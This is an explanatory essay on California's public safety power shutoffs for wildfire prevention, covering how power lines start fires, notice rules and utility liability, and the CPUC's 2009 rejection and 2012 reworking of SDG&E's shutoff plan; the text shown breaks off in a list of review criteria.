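# California's public safety power shutoffs as a precedent for cutting electricity on purpose

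## What a public safety power shutoff is

In a public safety power shutoff (PSPS), a utility deliberately and temporarily cuts power to lines that might start a wildfire in dangerous weather. Six investor-owned utilities, which are private power companies regulated by the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), can order one in California. The three large ones are Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E), Southern California Edison (SCE) and San Diego Gas & Electric (SDG&E); the others are Liberty Utilities, Bear Valley Electric Service and PacifiCorp. The CPUC's public guide, *Public Safety Power Shutoffs (PSPS)*, cites two sections of the state utilities code as the basis for the companies' authority and lists strong winds and heat among the conditions that can justify a shutoff. The best-known shutoffs, in October 2019, left more than two million people without power.

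Utilities shut off power lines because a line that carries no current can't throw a spark if it blows down. Everyone the line serves loses electricity, including people who live nowhere near dry brush.

### How a line starts a fire in wind

When a live wire breaks and falls, a fuse or circuit breaker should detect the short circuit and cut the current. But the ground resists the flow of electricity, so the fault can draw too little current to trigger either device. According to Texas A&M Engineering Experiment Station's *How Do Powerlines Cause Wildfires?*, this happens in as many as 30 percent of cases in which a single live wire breaks and falls. The wire then keeps arcing on the ground, sometimes for tens of minutes, and the utility often learns of it only when a customer calls to report an outage.

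A falling tree can tear down a power line. A branch that bridges two wires can catch fire and set off arcs several feet long. In one case, a branch touched a line on and off for 24 hours before the line burned through.

Wires can also start fires by touching each other. Utilities space them to stay apart in ordinary conditions, but when something swings two together, the contact sprays hot metal, and aluminium particles may keep burning as they fall. Failing equipment is another source of sparks. A typical circuit, the set of local lines fed from one point, has hundreds or even thousands of switches, insulators, transformers and other parts, too many to inspect often. A failing part may spark for some time at a level that conventional equipment can't detect.

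*$75k and a Dead Bird* (2026), an article on the environmental law blog Legal Planet, describes an October 1993 fire in which these faults combined. Santa Ana winds in San Bernardino snapped a section of SCE's 12,000-volt line, which then touched a 33,000-volt line. The extra voltage ran down the 12,000-volt line to a pole three-quarters of a mile away, where a piece of equipment exploded and ignited the brush. The Mill Creek fire burned 4,860 acres and about half a dozen homes.

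Utility equipment starts only a minority of California's wildfires, but when wind makes a power line fail, any resulting fire starts in windy conditions that make it harder to contain. A campfire or a cigarette can start a fire on a still day, when crews have a fair chance of stopping it. Mitchell (2013), in *Power line failures and catastrophic wildfires under extreme weather conditions*, described how extreme weather can cause several power-line ignitions across a wide area under conditions that promote explosive fire growth, as in California in 2007 and in Australia's Black Saturday fires of 2009.

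Better upkeep would prevent some of this, but SDG&E argues that it can't prevent all of it. SDG&E's *Public Safety Power Shutoffs* gives the example of 80-mile-an-hour gusts blowing a tarp or palm frond into a well-maintained line. A utility has an obvious interest in saying so, and plaintiffs have blamed old and neglected equipment for some very large fires. Still, the physical point seems right, since maintaining a line doesn't keep debris from blowing into it.

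### From forecast to restoration

SDG&E's procedure begins seven to ten days before a possible shutoff, when forecasts first show that conditions could become dangerous. The company refines the forecast three to six days out. Two days out, it starts to warn customers, critical facilities such as hospitals, and city, county and state agencies. Where it can, it repeats the warning about 24 hours, 12 hours and one to four hours before the shutoff.

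The Commission sets minimum notice times for all the utilities, and its staff compiled them in CPUC's *Staff's Unofficial Compendium of Public Safety Power Shutoff (PSPS) Guidelines and Rules* (2022). Utilities should first notify public safety partners, 48 to 72 hours ahead. The term covers the emergency services, water and telephone companies, local public power agencies, and the state's fire and emergency offices. Utilities should notify all other affected people 24 to 48 hours ahead, and again in the last one to four hours if possible. They send further notices when the power goes off, just before it returns, and once it is back. A utility that cancels a shutoff has two hours to tell everyone. The whole timetable applies "whenever possible", because the weather can change faster than forecast, and the Commission has accepted that it can't make advance notice an absolute duty.

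On the day, SDG&E weighs wind speed, temperature, humidity, the moisture in vegetation, reports from its field crews and information from fire agencies. If the risk looks high enough, it de-energizes the line, or disconnects it from its power supply. Extra switches let the company cut off part of a circuit and leave the rest running.

The power stays off after the wind drops. The wind may have brought down a wire or left a branch across two of them, and switching the current back on would then produce the arc that the shutoff was supposed to prevent. So SDG&E waits for a sustained lull, and then its crews patrol the line for fallen wires, debris and broken hardware. This takes four to eight hours, and crews work only in daylight. In mountain country they may need a helicopter, which can't fly safely unless the wind is below 35 miles an hour. They must repair any damage before the power comes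 back on.

If the wind dies at 5 p.m. on a November day, around sunset, the patrol can start at about 6:15 the next morning. If it finds nothing wrong, power returns between mid-morning and early afternoon, 17 to 21 hours after the wind died. If there is damage to repair or a second windy night, the outage can last for days. Neighbours may still have power, because two halves of one street can be on different circuits.

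### Lines, customers and people

Which customers lose power depends on the kind of line the utility switches off. Distribution lines deliver power at lower voltage to homes and businesses. They mostly branch outward from a substation with a single path to each user, so a cut stops supply to everyone beyond it but has only local effects (Hawker et al., 2024, *Management of extreme weather impacts on electricity grids*). Transmission lines carry bulk power at high voltage between regions and substations. Engineers build spare paths into that network, so losing one line often interrupts nobody, but an interruption that starts there can reach much further. A town in no danger from fire may lose power because the line that feeds it crosses fire-prone hills. The Commission's rules therefore require utilities to warn such places too, where possible.

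Utilities measure shutoffs by the number of customers affected. A customer is one metered account, which usually serves more than one person, so the figures tend to understate how many people lose power. Utilities also send notices to account holders. If a landlord holds the account, the utility may have no way to reach the tenants, let alone weekend visitors. The Commission has told utilities to work with local authorities to reach everyone in the area, and expects their methods for doing so to develop over time.

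Two further terms describe people whom an outage could seriously affect. A medical baseline customer is a household enrolled in a utility programme because someone there needs electricity for a medical reason. Access and functional needs is California's much broader legal term for people who may need extra help in an emergency. According to CPUC's *Evolution of PSPS Guidelines*, it covers people with disabilities, chronic conditions or injuries, older adults, children, pregnant women, and people who are poor, homeless, dependent on public transport or not fluent in English. Utilities know who has enrolled in medical baseline and must tell emergency responders how many of these customers are in the affected area. They have no complete list of the wider group, and the Commission concedes that compiling one may not be possible.

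### How a shutoff differs from a rotating outage

Rotating outages are another kind of deliberate blackout in California. The California Independent System Operator (CAISO), which manages the state's high-voltage grid, can order them when demand for electricity exceeds supply, to keep the whole system from collapsing. CAISO's *Rotating power outages* (2023) explains that the operator tells utilities how much demand to cut, and each utility follows its own plan for where to cut it. According to CPUC's *Why Do Power Outages Happen?*, the Commission requires every utility to keep such a plan ready. SCE stresses that it does not order these outages but must carry them out under state law. The outages are rare; those CAISO ordered on August 14 and 15, 2020, were the first in almost two decades. PG&E's *Rotating outages* estimates that they typically last one or two hours.

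Outages during a power shortage can be short because cutting one neighbourhood's demand relieves the grid about as well as cutting another's, so the outages can rotate. A public safety power shutoff has to cover the places where the hazard is, so the same windy, brushy districts lose power each time, and they stay without it until the wind has eased and the patrols are finished.

A grid operator that is short of supply cuts power to some customers to prevent a larger blackout. In a public safety power shutoff, by contrast, a company turns off the power to prevent some other harm, when there may be plenty of electricity and nothing yet broken. California's record is therefore useful for studying how power can be cut to avert a danger other than a shortage, including under what authority, with what warning and with what harm to people. Its lessons are limited, though, because the danger in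 California comes from the power lines themselves, so turning them off directly removes the source of ignition.

### Who decides and who reviews

The utility decides when to shut off power, and the Commission has declined to set a wind speed or any other fixed trigger. Utilities must publish the thresholds they use, but they may depart from them when actual conditions look different. The Commission does require utilities to use shutoffs only as a last resort and to weigh the reduced risk of fire against the harm the outage will do.

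Fire and emergency agencies are involved in shutoffs but cannot veto them. The California Department of Forestry and Fire Protection (Cal FIRE) and the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) receive early notice and help with public education, and fire agencies supply information about conditions. Any public safety partner may ask for a delay, but the utility may refuse. If a fire with some other cause breaks out in a blacked-out area and firefighters need electricity to pump water, the public might be safer with the lines on. The rules require utilities to plan for this case with their partners before the fire season.

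The Commission reviews shutoffs after they happen. Within ten business days after a shutoff ends, the utility must file a post-event report with the Commission explaining its decision, the weather, the alternatives it considered, the notices it sent, the complaints it received, any wind damage it found on the lines, and how it concluded that the benefit outweighed the risk. The Commission's staff then check whether the utility followed the rules on notice and mitigation. The Commission may separately choose to examine whether the utility should have cut the power at all. In June 2021, after the mass shutoffs of 2019, it acknowledged that it had not yet done this for any shutoff. This power of review is formally strong, but by then it had constrained decisions to cut power mostly through the possibility that the Commission would use it.

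### Why a careful utility may still pay for a fire

In most states, someone who wants a power company to pay for a burned house must prove negligence, a failure to take reasonable care. California also allows a claim called inverse condemnation. In ordinary condemnation, a government takes private land for a public purpose and pays for it. In inverse condemnation, the owner sues for payment because a public work has already taken or damaged the property. The federal Constitution requires payment only for a taking, but California's also requires it for damage. The owner doesn't have to show that anyone was careless, as Legal Planet's *Wildfire Liability in California* (2025) explains. The rule is meant to spread the cost of a public benefit over everyone who enjoys it.

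California seems to be alone in clearly applying this to private power companies. An appeal court took that step in 1999, in a lawsuit over the Mill Creek fire. It reasoned that SCE can condemn land for its lines much as a government can and runs those lines for the public's benefit. In 2012 a second court went further and found that SCE owed a telephone company $74,767.39, even though nobody had alleged negligence at the trial. A large bird had got past the guards on an SCE pole and electrocuted itself, and the resulting fault wrecked the telephone company's equipment.

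SCE has objected that a city can raise taxes to spread such losses, but a private utility needs the Commission's permission to raise its rates. The objection has some force, since in 2017 the Commission refused SDG&E that permission over an earlier fire. The California Court of Appeal rejected the objection in *Simple Avo Paradise Ranch, LLC v. Southern California Edison Company* (2024), a case about the 2017 Thomas Fire. The court held that one refusal doesn't establish what the Commission would do for SCE, and that the claim was legally sound.

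In a 2019 case about a blocked sewer, the California Supreme Court said that the doctrine covers damage only if it comes substantially from a risk inherent in the public work as deliberately designed, built or maintained. A policy of skimping on maintenance can count as such a risk. Because of this requirement, the common description of the doctrine as strict liability is a little too simple. The court has not directly ruled on how the requirement applies to power lines and wildfires.

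The sums are large enough to threaten the companies. PG&E filed for bankruptcy in 2019 facing about 750 lawsuits, and later agreed to a $13.5 billion settlement. The state responded in 2019 with a $21 billion fund to help utilities pay claims, and agreed in 2025 to add $18 billion. In 2026 Governor Gavin Newsom tried to limit what utilities owe, but the plan failed for lack of votes after fire survivors and insurers fought it, according to the Associated Press' *California Legislature to vote on wildfire reforms* (2026). Walters (2026), in *Despite lame duck status, Newsom could take a final shot*, noted speculation in late October that the governor might try again before leaving office in January.

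The doctrine gives utilities a financial reason to shut off power. A utility that leaves its lines on in a windstorm may have to pay for the property that burns, even if it was careful. If it turns them off, most of the immediate losses fall on the people without power, and SDG&E's terms of service can exempt it from liability for a reasonable shutoff. In the Thomas Fire litigation, the plaintiffs alleged that SCE had the authority to de-energize its lines on the day the fire started and chose not to, although the National Weather Service had issued a Red Flag Warning, its alert for weather in which fires start easily and spread fast.

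## The first plan and why regulators refused it, 2003 to 2009

California's first programme of wildfire shutoffs was temporary. SCE ran it from October 2003 to 2005 in mountain forests full of dead trees. In December 2008 SDG&E asked the Commission for permanent approval to cut power whenever its back country was dry and windy enough. The Commission refused in September 2009 because the company hadn't shown that the outages would make people safer. But in the same decision it confirmed that SDG&E could cut power in an emergency, under laws that apply to every electric utility in the state.

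### Edison's outages in the dead forests

In March 2003 the governor declared an emergency because bark beetles were killing forests, and directed utilities to clear the dead trees near their lines, which was slow work. Rosenblum (2003), testifying for SCE before a congressional committee that September, expected the company to remove more than 350,000 trees, often clearing 100 feet or more on each side of a line.

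Until the trees were removed, a strong wind could blow them onto live wires. On October 24, with wildfires already burning in the region, Southern California Edison (2003) announced that it might shut off power in the San Bernardino and San Jacinto mountains when winds were high and humidity was low, which it called a "protective outage". The policy covered about 31,000 customers, whom the company would try to warn by automated telephone calls. It also advised them to use flashlights instead of candles, which can start fires. Opponents of SDG&E's plan stressed that danger six years later.

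SCE cut the power only once, on October 26 and 27, 2003, around the mountain town of Idyllwild. According to CPUC's *Review of SDG&E's Power Shut-Off Plan*, the main chapter of the 2009 decision, about 4,000 customers lost power for 26 hours. In a press release during the outage, Southern California Edison (2003) put the number at about 5,000 and included a second community, Forest Falls. Crews inspected the lines before turning them back on and found trees lying on them in six places.

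SCE concluded that it had prevented a potentially catastrophic wildfire. That is plausible, but a fallen tree doesn't always start a fire, and nobody can say how many of the six would have.

The company had started the programme on its own, and the Commission authorised it later. The programme ended in August 2005, once crews had cleared the dead and diseased trees.

### The fires of October 2007

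Santa Ana winds are strong, dry winds that blow from the interior of Southern California towards the coast, mostly in autumn and early winter. In October 2007 they drove dozens of wildfires, which burned 780 square miles and killed 17 people, according to the CPUC's *Decision Granting Petition to Modify Decision 09-09-030 and Adopting Fire Safety Requirements* (2012). Power lines reportedly started fires that burned more than 334 of those square miles, or about 43 percent.

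Three of these fires involved SDG&E's lines. The Witch Fire began near the town of Ramona at 12:35 p.m. on October 21, allegedly when power lines arced. It later merged with the Guejito Fire, which allegedly began when something touched a wire. Together they burned 197,990 acres and 1,624 buildings and killed two people. The Rice Fire, which allegedly began when a tree branch hit a line, burned 9,472 acres and 248 buildings.

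When the Commission ruled on the shutoff plan in 2009, it was still investigating all three fires, and SDG&E maintained that nobody had established the role of its lines with certainty. But investigators from Cal FIRE and the Commission's staff attributed all three to the company's equipment, as CPUC (2017) recounts in a later case.

By September 2009 SDG&E had already agreed to pay insurers $740 million over the fires, according to the Los Angeles Times' *PUC rejects San Diego utility’s plan to turn off power*. In 2017 the Commission refused to let SDG&E pass its costs from the same fires on to customers. Elias (2018) puts those costs at more than $379 million.

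### What SDG&E proposed

SDG&E filed its application on December 22, 2008, and planned to start the shutoffs in September 2009. It asked the Commission to review the plan and to change SDG&E's terms of service. According to CPUC's *Summary of SDG&E's Application*, the new wording of Tariff Rule 14 would have stated that SDG&E owed customers nothing for the costs of a shutoff.

The plan was part of a wider fire-safety programme. SDG&E was also replacing wooden poles with steel ones, inspecting lines more often, trimming trees, and changing the settings on its reclosers. A recloser is a switch that cuts power after a fault and then automatically tries to restore it, which can send current back into a fallen wire. SDG&E would turn reclosers off during a Red Flag Warning.

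The CPUC's *Summary of SDG&E's Community Fire Safety Program* lists five criteria for a shutoff. SDG&E would cut power to an area only when conditions there met all five at once.

| Criterion | Threshold |
|---|---|
| Moisture in living plants | 75 percent of dry weight or less |
| Moisture in dead vegetation | 10 percent of dry weight or less |
| Relative humidity | 20 percent or less |
| Red Flag Warning | In force for high wind or low humidity (a warning for dry lightning didn't count) |
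| Wind at the height of a pole top | Sustained wind of 35 mph, or gusts of 55 mph with sustained wind of 30 mph |

The weather stations measured wind closer to the ground, where SDG&E estimated it was 15 percent weaker, so the company would act on readings of 30 mph, or 25 mph with gusts of 48 mph.

SDG&E drew 17 shutoff areas, each with its own weather station. The areas contained 59,130 customers and 129,976 people, about 4 percent of the company's totals. A neighbourhood would come out of the plan only if its lines were buried. New steel poles weren't enough, even though SDG&E designed them to withstand gusts of 85 mph.

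SDG&E would telephone customers four to six hours before a likely shutoff and again two to three hours before it, though a sudden change in the forecast could reduce this to one call or none. The Commission's later rules set a much longer notice period for the public, 24 to 48 hours. The power would stay off until sustained winds had remained at or below 25 mph for two hours and crews had inspected the lines. SDG&E expected outages to last 12 to 72 hours.

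The company offered to open shelters, drive people on life support to medical facilities, give $250 debit cards to low-income and medical baseline customers, and buy six large generators for the local water districts. It initially estimated that the plan would cost $14 million to $24 million to set up and $7 million to $11 million a year to run, assuming two shutoffs a year.

To estimate how often it would cut power, SDG&E applied the criteria to old weather records, an exercise it called a backcast. It found 14 days in eight years on which it would have shut off power somewhere. On those days, an average of 9,475 customers, or 23,826 people, would have lost power, for an average of 13 hours. One day would have affected 68 customers and another 35,746. October 21 and 22, 2007, account for more than half of the customers in the backcast.

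The company then considered which fires the shutoffs might have prevented. It had identified 167 fires related to its lines since August 2003 and associated 13 of them with high winds. It was confident that the weather had met all five criteria in three of those cases (a one-acre fire at Descanso in 2004, the Guejito Fire and the Rice Fire). It lacked the data to judge the other ten. Three was therefore the minimum number of fires that met the criteria, but the opponents treated it as the total.

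The company conceded that the plan would not have cut power before the Witch Fire started. Conditions around Ramona did not meet the criteria until 8:58 p.m., more than eight hours later.

### The case against the plan

SCE was the only other party to support the plan. Its opponents included six water districts, the county's schools, telephone and cable companies, the state farm bureau, disability and consumer advocates, and two divisions of the Commission's own staff. More than 100 people spoke at two public hearings and a workshop in April 2009, according to CPUC's *Procedural Background and Chronology*, and most of the public comments the Commission received were hostile.

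The opponents argued first that a shutoff would replace one source of fire with many others. People without electricity light candles and lanterns. They cook on barbecues and camp stoves, especially if the food in the freezer is about to spoil, and some run generators they haven't maintained or don't know how to use. A consumer group, the Utility Consumers' Action Network, added that people would drive farther to find open shops and restaurants, and that sparks from vehicles already caused 11.6 percent of fires. A homeowner who wired a generator into the house without disconnecting the house from the grid could also re-energize the utility's line, which would bring back the fire hazard and endanger crews who believed the line was dead.

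If a fire started during a shutoff, people might be unable to report it. Telephone and cable networks had backup batteries and generators, but service could begin to fail after four to 12 hours, and companies would have to refuel or replace equipment at hundreds of sites. Many customers would be unable to use their phones even sooner, because about 37 percent of households with landlines had only cordless handsets, which need mains power. Without phones, television or the internet, people might also miss an order to evacuate. In October 2007 the authorities had used an automated calling system, known as reverse 911, to reach nearly 200,000 people.

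Firefighters might run out of water during a shutoff. The water districts had 39 critical pumping stations in the shutoff areas with no backup power. Once the pumps stopped, firefighters would have only the water already in tanks and small reservoirs, which a major fire could exhaust within hours. SDG&E's six generators were too few, since its own backcast showed that more than 30 of these stations would have lost power at once in October 2007. The districts estimated that equipping all 39 with backup power would cost $8 million. Jennifer Healy of the Padre Dam water district told county supervisors that SDG&E would "create actual emergencies" (Raftery, 2009, *Supervisors Urge CPUC to Pull Plug on SDG&E Plan*).

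The shutoffs would endanger some people even if no fire started. The shutoff areas contained 902 medical baseline customers, 590 of whom relied on life-support equipment. Other residents used electric wheelchairs or had to keep medicines cold. SDG&E would pay to drive medically fragile customers to a hospital, but the customers or their insurers would have to pay for the care. The areas also had 65 public schools with almost 20,000 pupils, and none of the schools had backup power.

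A shutoff would make evacuation harder. Traffic signals, street lights and petrol pumps wouldn't work, and an elderly or disabled person might be unable to lift a garage door by hand. SDG&E's plan would have cut power to Ramona at 8:58 p.m. on October 21, 2007. At 9:14 p.m., residents received calls telling them to leave because of the Witch Fire. The power was still on, so they got the calls and left with the lights working.

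The opponents also questioned the company's motives. The plan would reduce the risk of fires from SDG&E's own lines, for which it was liable, while increasing risks that fell on other people, such as a fire from a customer's candle or a death after a failed call for help. This is a good argument against letting the company judge whether the benefits exceed the harms, since it would bear few of the harms. It doesn't prove that the plan was bad, because a company can do something useful for selfish reasons.

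Some opponents thought the wind threshold was too low. They said the Commission's construction rules, General Order 95, already required SDG&E to build and maintain lines that could withstand much stronger winds, so the company wanted to turn off customers' power in weather its lines should survive. A cable industry association argued that better maintenance could have prevented all three fires SDG&E listed.

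### The presumption and the two tests

The Commission began from "a strong presumption that power should stay on". It relied on section 330(g) of the Public Utilities Code, in which the legislature declared that reliable electric service is of the utmost importance to safety, health and welfare. The burden was therefore on SDG&E to justify cutting the power.

SDG&E had argued that its plan concerned public safety, and so did not rest on costs and benefits. The Commission answered that electricity is itself a safety measure, because traffic signals, life support, water pumps and telephones all depend on it. Once it had accepted this, it could no longer treat the case as one of safety against convenience. It had to compare two sets of dangers, and it set two tests for doing so:

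1. The plan had to reduce the total number of wildfire ignitions in hazardous conditions, counting any that the outage itself would cause.
2. The benefits of the plan had to outweigh its harms to the people and communities without power.

The plan would fail if it failed either test. The Commission found that it failed both.

SDG&E had tried to show that shutoffs would cause few new fires. It cited state figures for 2003 to 2007, in which only 71 of 55,636 equipment-related fires came from generators. The Commission replied that few people run a generator on an ordinary day, so the figure was a poor guide to a day when a shutoff gave thousands of people a reason to run one. It also pointed out that generators, grills, fireplaces and similar sources had caused 671 fires in those records, compared with 343 for power lines. Nobody knew how many fires in either group had become wildfires.

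SDG&E also argued that a shutoff would prevent fires in clothes dryers, microwave ovens and other appliances. The Commission thought that people would mostly do their laundry and cooking before or after the outage. The company said that its system already had more than 5,000 outages a year and that the plan would add only one or two. But the average SDG&E customer spent less than two hours a year without power, while a planned shutoff would last at least 12 hours. Customers who knew that in advance would be much more likely to start a generator.

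These are sensible replies, and they justify the finding that SDG&E hadn't proved its case. But the Commission also concluded that the plan would "more likely than not" increase the risk of ignitions. That conclusion rested on thin evidence, largely a prediction that 90,000 people without power for a day would light tens of thousands of candles, stoves and fires, and a belief that the resulting danger could equal or exceed the danger from the lines. No party had measured how often such things start wildfires. Nor had any party asked for an evidentiary hearing, as CPUC's *Assignment of the Proceeding* notes, so nobody cross-examined a witness on the point.

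### Does the 3 percent argument work?

The Commission also relied on figures from the Mussey Grade Road Alliance, a local group that opposed the plan. Power lines caused about 3 percent of all wildfires in Southern California, and about 1 percent of those larger than 100 acres. The Commission inferred that even a small percentage increase in fires from other causes would be a greater threat than the fires caused by power lines.

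The arithmetic itself is correct. Of every 100 wildfires, power lines start three and other causes start 97. If a shutoff prevents all three, an increase of 3/97, or about 3.1 percent, in the other fires cancels the gain. For the larger fires, the figure is 1/99, or about 1 percent.

But this treats every fire as equally bad. *Respiratory hospitalizations and wildfire smoke* lists the five major fires of October 2007 in San Diego County, counting the Witch and Guejito fires as one. The fires that SDG&E's lines started account for about 56 percent of the area burned. If shutoffs had prevented those fires, the others would have had to burn more than twice as much land as they did to bring the total back to the same level. That week is an extreme case, and SDG&E's plan would not have prevented the Witch Fire anyway, but the pattern has held since. According to CPUC's *Wildfire and Wildfire Safety*,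 utility equipment has caused less than 10 percent of reported wildfires in California but roughly half of the most destructive ones.

Wind probably explains much of this. *Some Wildfire Ignition Causes Pose More Risk of Destroying Houses than Others*, a study of fires outside California, found that power-line fires that destroyed houses began in significantly worse fire weather than those that didn't. Each of the power-line fires that destroyed houses destroyed its first one on the day it started.

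The Commission could reply that a candle or generator fire during a shutoff would start in the same dangerous wind, so it shouldn't count as an ordinary fire either. Most wind-related line fires were also small, and ten of the 13 on SDG&E's list together burned only 145 acres. But a line can fail in remote brush where nobody sees it, while a candle usually burns in an occupied house. The average line fire would probably be worse, but the decision contains no evidence of how much worse.

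The second problem is that the 3 percent figure describes a whole region over whole years. SDG&E wanted to cut power on the roughly two days a year when wind was most likely to break a line, in areas with 4 percent of its customers. If lines caused 30 percent of the fires in those areas on those days, fires from other causes would have to rise by 43 percent to cancel the benefit of the shutoffs. If lines caused half, the other fires would have to double.

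Nobody knew the true local figure, but it was probably well above 3 percent. Keeley, Guzman-Morales and colleagues (2021), in *Ignitions explain more than climate or weather*, found that failing power lines had been the dominant cause of fires during Santa Ana winds in the preceding decade. The Commission didn't have that study in 2009, but it could still have seen that an annual average was the wrong figure to use for a few windy days.

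A better test would compare fires prevented with fires caused in the same places on the same days. SDG&E's data allow a rough version. The backcast starts in February 2002 and the list of fires in August 2003, so the opponents were mixing two periods when they asked what good it was to shut off power 13 times to prevent three fires. After August 2003, the backcast includes eight shutoff days, which would have affected about 95,000 customers in total, counting customers once for each day they lost power. Preventing three fires would therefore mean about one for every 32,000 customers who lost power.

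The plan would have caused as many wildfires as it prevented if one customer in 32,000 had accidentally started one during an outage. That rate is low enough to make the Commission's worry reasonable. But nobody knew whether the real rate was higher or lower, so the Commission had little evidence for its prediction that the plan would make things worse. Later evidence on fires that shutoffs may have prevented is somewhat better.

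### Why the plan failed the second test

The Commission had a stronger case on the balance of benefits and harms. SDG&E had provided no analysis comparing them, even allowing for the shelters, generators and debit cards. The Commission could also name specific dangers the company hadn't dealt with, above all water pumps losing power.

Its main point was that a shutoff doesn't prevent fires from other causes and may make them deadlier. The Cedar Fire of October 2003, which burned 280,275 acres and killed 14 people, began as a lost hunter's signal fire. If a fire like that reached a town without power, residents would have less warning and firefighters would have less water. SDG&E promised to restore power whenever a public safety agency ordered it to, but said this could take up to two hours, and a fire in a Santa Ana wind might reach the town before then.

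The plan's benefits looked small partly because the Commission declined to count the Guejito and Rice fires, two large fires that SDG&E said the plan would have prevented. The Commission understandably didn't want to prejudge its own investigations into them, but that left only the one-acre Descanso fire on the company's list. The Commission might have reached a less confident conclusion if it had waited for the investigations to finish.

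SDG&E also had a cheaper alternative of its own. At a July 2009 meeting, the company said its new recloser settings, which were not part of the shutoff plan, would have prevented the Witch Fire. The Commission wanted to know whether those settings and stronger lines could replace what it called "the drastic step of shutting off power".

SCE's earlier programme did not help SDG&E's case either. The Commission read it as showing that shutoffs may be appropriate in an emergency and should end with it. SCE had faced an unusual number of dead trees and ended its programme once they were gone, but SDG&E wanted to cut power in winds that returned every year. The Commission's rules already required SDG&E to operate safely in those winds.

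### The vote

SDG&E had announced it would start the plan in September 2009 whether or not the Commission had ruled. Water districts, schools and advocacy groups asked for a restraining order, and in August the commissioners granted it 3–2, as East County Magazine's *CPUC Pulls Plug on SDG&E Plan to Shut Off Power* (2009) reported. John Bohn and Rachelle Chong voted against it. According to Electricity Forum's *Plan to shut down power plants blocked*, Bohn thought the company should make such decisions itself and remain liable for them.

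The commissioners also had two opposing drafts to choose from. Timothy Simon, the commissioner in charge of the case, proposed approving the plan on conditions that included consulting Cal FIRE and San Diego's emergency office before each shutoff, according to KPBS's *CPUC Issues Recommendations on SDG&E Shut-Off Plan* (2009). Timothy Kenney, the administrative law judge, proposed rejecting it. Kenney's *Decision Denying Without Prejudice San Diego Gas & Electric Company’s Application* (2009) described the case as a conflict between two basic goals, continuous electric service and public safety.

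On September 10 the Commission rejected the plan by four votes to one, with Simon dissenting. Chong joined the majority and reserved the right to add a separate concurring opinion. At the hearing she said that opposition from the county sheriff, the county emergency office and Cal FIRE had influenced her, and that any new plan should have more support from first responders. She also worried that people would lose access to emergency information, according to Insurance Journal's *California Regulators Nix San Diego Utility’s Wildfire Plan* (2009).

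The refusal was "without prejudice", so SDG&E could apply again. CPUC's *Decision Denying Without Prejudice San Diego Gas & Electric Company's Application* (2009) directed the company to work with its opponents on a joint fire-prevention programme. Any new request for shutoffs would need a cost-benefit study that addressed both tests.

### What the refusal left standing

SDG&E already had the authority to turn off the power under two sections of the Public Utilities Code, and the Commission stated that its refusal of the plan did not affect that authority. Section 451 requires every utility to provide the service and equipment necessary for the safety, health, comfort and convenience of its customers and the public. Section 399.2(a) makes each electric company responsible for operating its own distribution grid safely and reliably, and lists "service turnons and turnoffs" among the company's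 tasks.

The Commission read the two passages together as a duty to operate safely, which requires a utility to cut power when public safety depends on it, though neither passage mentions wildfire. Its example was a Santa Ana wind strong enough to exceed the system's design limits and threaten to topple power lines onto dry brush. The utility alone would decide when to cut power. The Commission would review the decision afterward, and could also settle then whether Tariff Rule 14 protected the utility from claims.

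The Commission rejected a plan that included published thresholds, two telephone warnings, shelters and generators, but left in place SDG&E's authority to shut off power without any of them. Voice of San Diego's *Despite Ruling, SDG&E Shut-Offs Could Still Happen* pointed out that residents could now lose power without the warnings and equipment the plan might have given them. Bohn saw the difference as mainly financial, since without the Commission's approval SDG&E would not have the reduced liability it wanted.

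Whether a windy day counted as an emergency also depended on how much wind the lines could withstand, which the Commission did not decide. SDG&E later said that most of its lines could withstand gusts of 56 mph, one mph above the gust speed in the plan the Commission had just refused, and that it might cut power in stronger gusts. The Commission's safety staff and ratepayer advocates said the law required the lines to withstand at least 91 mph. The Commission did not take up the dispute until its 2012 decision.

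## How shutoffs became routine, 2012 to mid-2019

In September 2010, Disability Rights Advocates brought the question of how much wind SDG&E's lines had to withstand back to the Commission. During talks on the joint fire-prevention programme, SDG&E had told its opponents that it still intended to cut power when winds exceeded the design limits of its poles and other conditions, such as a Red Flag Warning, also favoured a shutoff. According to the group, the company refused to commit to any plan for warning customers or for helping them with shelters, generators or evacuation. The group asked the Commission to make SDG&E commit to one.

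SDG&E replied that the petition was unnecessary because the law already implied such a duty. SCE was more worried, because it sometimes had to cut power at once, for instance after a vehicle hit a pole. It didn't want staff in an emergency to have to decide whether the danger was great enough to cut power without calling customers first. In April 2012 the CPUC granted the petition in Decision 12-04-024, reasoning that if SDG&E already had the duty, an order would merely formalise it. SDG&E must warn customers and reduce the harm to them as far as is "feasible and appropriate", which partly addresses SCE's concern.

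### How much wind a pole can take

The Commission's construction rules set a basic wind load for poles of 8 pounds per square foot at elevations up to 3,000 feet, where SDG&E had about 90 percent of its overhead lines. Under the formula the Commission used, *load = 0.00256 × V²*, with V in miles per hour, 8 pounds corresponds to a wind of 56 mph. The rules then multiply the load by a safety factor, which is 4 for a new wooden pole of the highest grade. Because load rises with the square of the wind speed, such a pole can withstand twice the basic wind speed, or 112 mph. The utility must replace the pole once ageing has reduced the factor to 2.67, which corresponds to 91 mph.

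The Commission's safety staff and ratepayer advocates took this to mean that such a pole must not fail below 91 mph, and that a shutoff at 56 mph would therefore be unreasonable. SCE and SDG&E answered that 56 mph was the design standard, and that the safety factor existed because wood varies in strength. Douglas fir poles have an average strength of 8,000 pounds per square inch with a standard deviation of 1,600, so about one in 40 is weaker than 4,800. SCE calculated that 0.01 percent of new, fully loaded poles would fail at 56 mph, 0.1 percent at 70 mph and half at 112 mph.

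SDG&E's own estimate, based on the loads its poles typically carried, was that 30 to 68 of every million top-grade poles would fail at 60 mph and 2,683 to 9,761 would fail at 90 mph. The Commission thought the real rates were probably lower, because wind seldom strikes a whole structure at a right angle and many poles were stronger than SDG&E had assumed. But it accepted that the risk rose steeply above 56 mph.

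The utilities had the better argument about what to do on a windy day, because a pole that is likely to break poses the same fire danger whether or not it should have been stronger. But poles were only a small part of the problem. SDG&E attributed 969 failures between January 2000 and mid-2011 to strong winds. Fewer than 10 percent of them involved poles or their supporting hardware, and most were electrical. The same records listed 13 fires that wind-related failures may have started, about one for every 75 failures.

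The Commission declined to forbid shutoffs in winds below 91 mph, a ban it thought would be extremely dangerous. It didn't make 56 mph a trigger either, and as a general principle SDG&E was to keep the power on even above that speed. The Commission left the correct reading of the construction rules to another proceeding.

### Judging a shutoff afterwards

The 2012 decision confirmed that SDG&E could shut off power under sections 451 and 399.2(a), and that the Commission could review each shutoff later. It listed what a review might consider:

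- The presumption from 2009 that power should stay on still applies, and SDG&E must show that the shutoff was necessary for public safety.
- SDG&E should use other measures where it can. It could set relays to cut power within milliseconds when a line falls, and turn off reclosers.
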